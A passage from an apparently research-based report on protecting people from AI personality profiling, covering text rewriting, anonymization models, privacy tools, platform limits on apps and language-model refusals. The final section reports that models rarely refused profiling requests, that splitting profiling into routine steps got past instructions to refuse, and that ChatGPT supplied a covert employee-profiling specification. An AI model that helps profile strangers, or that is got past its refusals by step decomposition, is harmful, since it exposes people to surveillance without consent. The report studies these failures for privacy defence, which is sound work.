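Ruth's brother could also lower his estimated openness by adding Likes. In the toy model, Liking Fishing and Trucks as well as Museums and Poetry would bring it down to 3.5, the average. He wouldn't need the platform's permission, but he would need to know which pages lower the estimate, and his friends would see the new Likes on his profile. Some people already falsify their data. In a 2013 Pew poll, 39% of African-American teenagers and 21% of white teenagers said they had posted fake information on their profiles.

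False statements seem to offer little protection against AI agents that compile dossiers. *Profiling for Pennies* tested planting invented facts on personal pages and adding text that told models to ignore the real content. Neither defense succeeded in more than 0.23% of attempts against four language models.

Rewriting a post is more promising, although the writer has to find the words that reveal personal information. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short synthetic comments, told them which fact a language model could infer from each, such as the writer's age, job or location, and asked them to rewrite the comments to prevent the inference. Participants' rewrites prevented it 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, prevented it 24% of the time when it replaced them with placeholders and 12%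 when it substituted vaguer words, counting only comments where it found something to remove.

One comment described an executed monarch's ghost in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the Residenz to "a famous palace", but the model still inferred that the writer was in Munich. A participant blocked the inference by calling the place a "local ghost story spot", calling the monarch a man and dropping the word "ornate".

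Wang and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word and gives 1 when they are identical, to measure how much meaning the rewrites preserved. Most rewrites scored above 0.9, and the successful ones scored slightly lower than the failures. The measure may understate the loss, because a rewrite of a ghost story can keep most of the words but remove the palace that made the story worth telling.

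The researchers also sorted 124 of the rewrites by method. Paraphrasing was the most common method but worked least often (37%). Replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67% of cases, and adding false or irrelevant details worked in 58% (7 of 12). The researchers chose the sample to contain similar numbers of successes and failures, so these figures allow a rough comparison of methods but overstate how often each succeeds.

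Newer systems automate the search for revealing words. One language model, the attacker, guesses the author's attributes, and a second rewrites the text to defeat the guess. They can repeat this for several rounds. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) attributes substantial gains to these rounds, but criticises existing systems for fixing a single balance between privacy and usefulness in advance. *GRASP* (2026) trains one model to guess, rewrite, and judge how much meaning survives. *AgentStealth* (2025) trains small models in a similar way. If a user can run one at home, no other company has to see the original post.

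Other researchers rewrite text to hide who wrote it. *TAROT* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2024) explains that heavy rewriting often spoils the text, while light rewriting leaves the author recognisable. Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, trained a model that evaded several automated detectors on Reddit posts by 68,000 authors while keeping the writing quality high. Tailoring the rewriting to each author seems to add little. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025), a detector's F1 score on Yelp reviews was 0.42 after a plain paraphrase and 0.40 after a tailored one.

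Hiding a personality is a different problem from hiding a home town or an author's name. Signs of a trait are spread thinly over hundreds of posts, whereas a home town may appear in one phrase. When Harbison and Goel blanked out 30% to 40% of the words in student essays, a language model estimated agreeableness about as accurately as before. Editing a few revealing words would therefore probably do little. Having a language model rewrite everything might remove more of the signs, but it might also remove the writer's own voice.

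Even a rewriting tool that worked on personality would give one person little extra protection. If it halved the correlation between a model's estimates and extraversion scores from 0.40 to 0.20, the 95% range for an individual's score would widen only from ±1.80 to ±1.92 standard deviations, because the original estimate was already so uncertain. If everyone used the tool, it would hinder advertisers much more. The tenth of users with the highest estimates would average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion instead of 0.70.

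Rewriting mainly protects the writer. It can also protect their contacts slightly, since a model can infer things about people from the messages they receive, but it won't help a contact much if only one of their twenty friends does it.

### Tools that show people their profile or suggest settings

Most people are bad at guessing what their writing reveals. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants spotted 48% of the facts that a model could infer, compared with 40% for random guessing.

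*Raising Awareness of Conveyed Personality In Social Media Traces* (Xu, Gou and colleagues, 2017) describes PersonalityInsights, a tool that estimated a user's Big Five scores from their Facebook posts with the LIWC dictionary. It showed which posts and words contributed most and let the user edit, hide or delete them. Sixteen people recruited through a technology company's Facebook group tried both the tool and a version that explained the Big Five but gave no analysis.

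Participants became more aware that their posts conveyed a personality and more concerned about it, and they attributed both changes mostly to the version with the analysis. But they made only about one edit each. Some didn't know how to reword a post when the tool flagged articles and prepositions. Others wanted to keep a record of who they used to be, or feared that editing old posts would look fake. On average, they rated the profile's accuracy a neutral 3 out of 5. Nobody took a personality questionnaire to check the scores, so the scores may have been wrong.

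VeilMe, an earlier tool, also showed people their computed traits, but it was designed to let them choose who else could see the scores. Xu and colleagues report that it effectively supported various privacy tasks. Users control only the scores inside the tool, however, and anyone who can read their posts can compute new ones.

*Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (Minkus and Memon, 2014) used personality traits to recommend Facebook privacy settings. Its website, MyPrivacy, asked users seven questions, four of them about neuroticism. It then found the 18 most similar people in a survey, excluding those unhappy with their own settings, and suggested the average of their settings. Of the 102 people who tested it, 84% found the suggestions appropriate, compared with 73% of 97 people who unknowingly received the most popular settings instead. With groups of this size, that gap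 could just about be due to chance.

Personality probably contributed little to the result. Neuroticism, measured with four questions, had a correlation of only 0.09 with how private people's settings were, while concern about online privacy, measured with one question, had a correlation of 0.27.

These tools have to collect or infer the trait they are supposed to protect. MyPrivacy asks for it openly. In *Privacy Perceiver*, Raber and Krüger (2018) tried to infer people's concern about privacy from their Facebook and Twitter posts, aiming to recommend settings without asking them questions. The method would analyse the posts of the people who least want this done, and produce a new score about them. Raber and Krüger report that it beat random guessing on most measures, but they didn't compare it with guessing the average.

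A settings tool can protect its user from strangers, but not from the platform, and it doesn't protect the user's contacts. The settings are also a weak signal of personality. PersonalityInsights offers protection only if its user acts on what it shows.

### Limits on what apps can collect

Platforms can protect people who take no action themselves. Facebook ended apps' access to data about users' friends, which Kogan had used to collect information on tens of millions of people who never took his survey. In April 2018 Facebook also stopped apps from asking for users' religious and political views, relationship details, and education and work history.

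This protects contacts only from collection through Facebook's official channel for apps. Raber and Krüger had their participants befriend a test account and then read the profiles with an automated browser, so the researchers could see everything a friend could. AI agents can now read public profiles without special software.

The limits don't restrict Facebook itself. According to *Performing Platform Governance*, users could opt out of advertising based on categories such as employer or relationship status, but not out of targeted advertising altogether. Under the small print, Facebook could still use the same information to place them in other categories. Facebook removed sensitive interests from its advertising options in 2022, but Goethals and colleagues cite a report by the news site The Markup that "Spanish Language" remained after "Hispanic Culture" was removed.

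A platform's inferences can also leak to outsiders. According to *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), language models can infer private attributes from the advertisements a person sees, which could expose even people who post nothing.

The limits also hurt independent researchers, who had used quiz apps to match questionnaires to Likes and have found no equal replacement. In 2023 Goethals and colleagues were still testing cloaking on Likes from myPersonality, which closed in 2012. Outsiders can therefore say little about how well Facebook's current models estimate personality. Exempting academics from the limits would not be a simple fix, because Kogan was an academic.

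Websites that publish information about other people can also help. *Profiling for Pennies* suggests that universities and employers remove hidden data, such as location, from photos and documents, and leave out full names where they aren't needed. This protects people without requiring them to do anything. In a test with 30 volunteers, 75% found information about themselves that someone had published without their consent.

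### Refusals by language models

A language model that refused to profile strangers would protect everyone from profiling by its users, including people who have never heard of trait scores. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models refuse inconsistently. In tests by Di Cursi and colleagues, GPT-4's safety filters blocked a small share of personality requests, while GPT-4o and o3 looked up X users for Alizadeh and colleagues without refusing.

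Telling a model to refuse doesn't reliably help. *Profiling for Pennies* gave four models standing instructions to decline privacy-related tasks, then ran a profiling program on them. Three never refused, and GPT-4o refused in about 7% of cases at one of the program's four stages. The program divides profiling into routine steps, such as extracting facts from a page, which may look harmless individually.

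Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, submitted 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. It gave substantive help with 33 (60%). When asked for a product that would covertly profile employees' psychology, it supplied a specification with legal caveats. The researchers wrote the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance and ran each once, so 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with trait profiling.

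Refusing every request to infer an author's attributes would also block legitimate ones. A model can't determine whether the posts belong to the person asking, and systems that rewrite text to protect its author need a model that will guess the author's attributes. Someone who wants to profile a stranger can avoid refusals by running an open model on their own computer.
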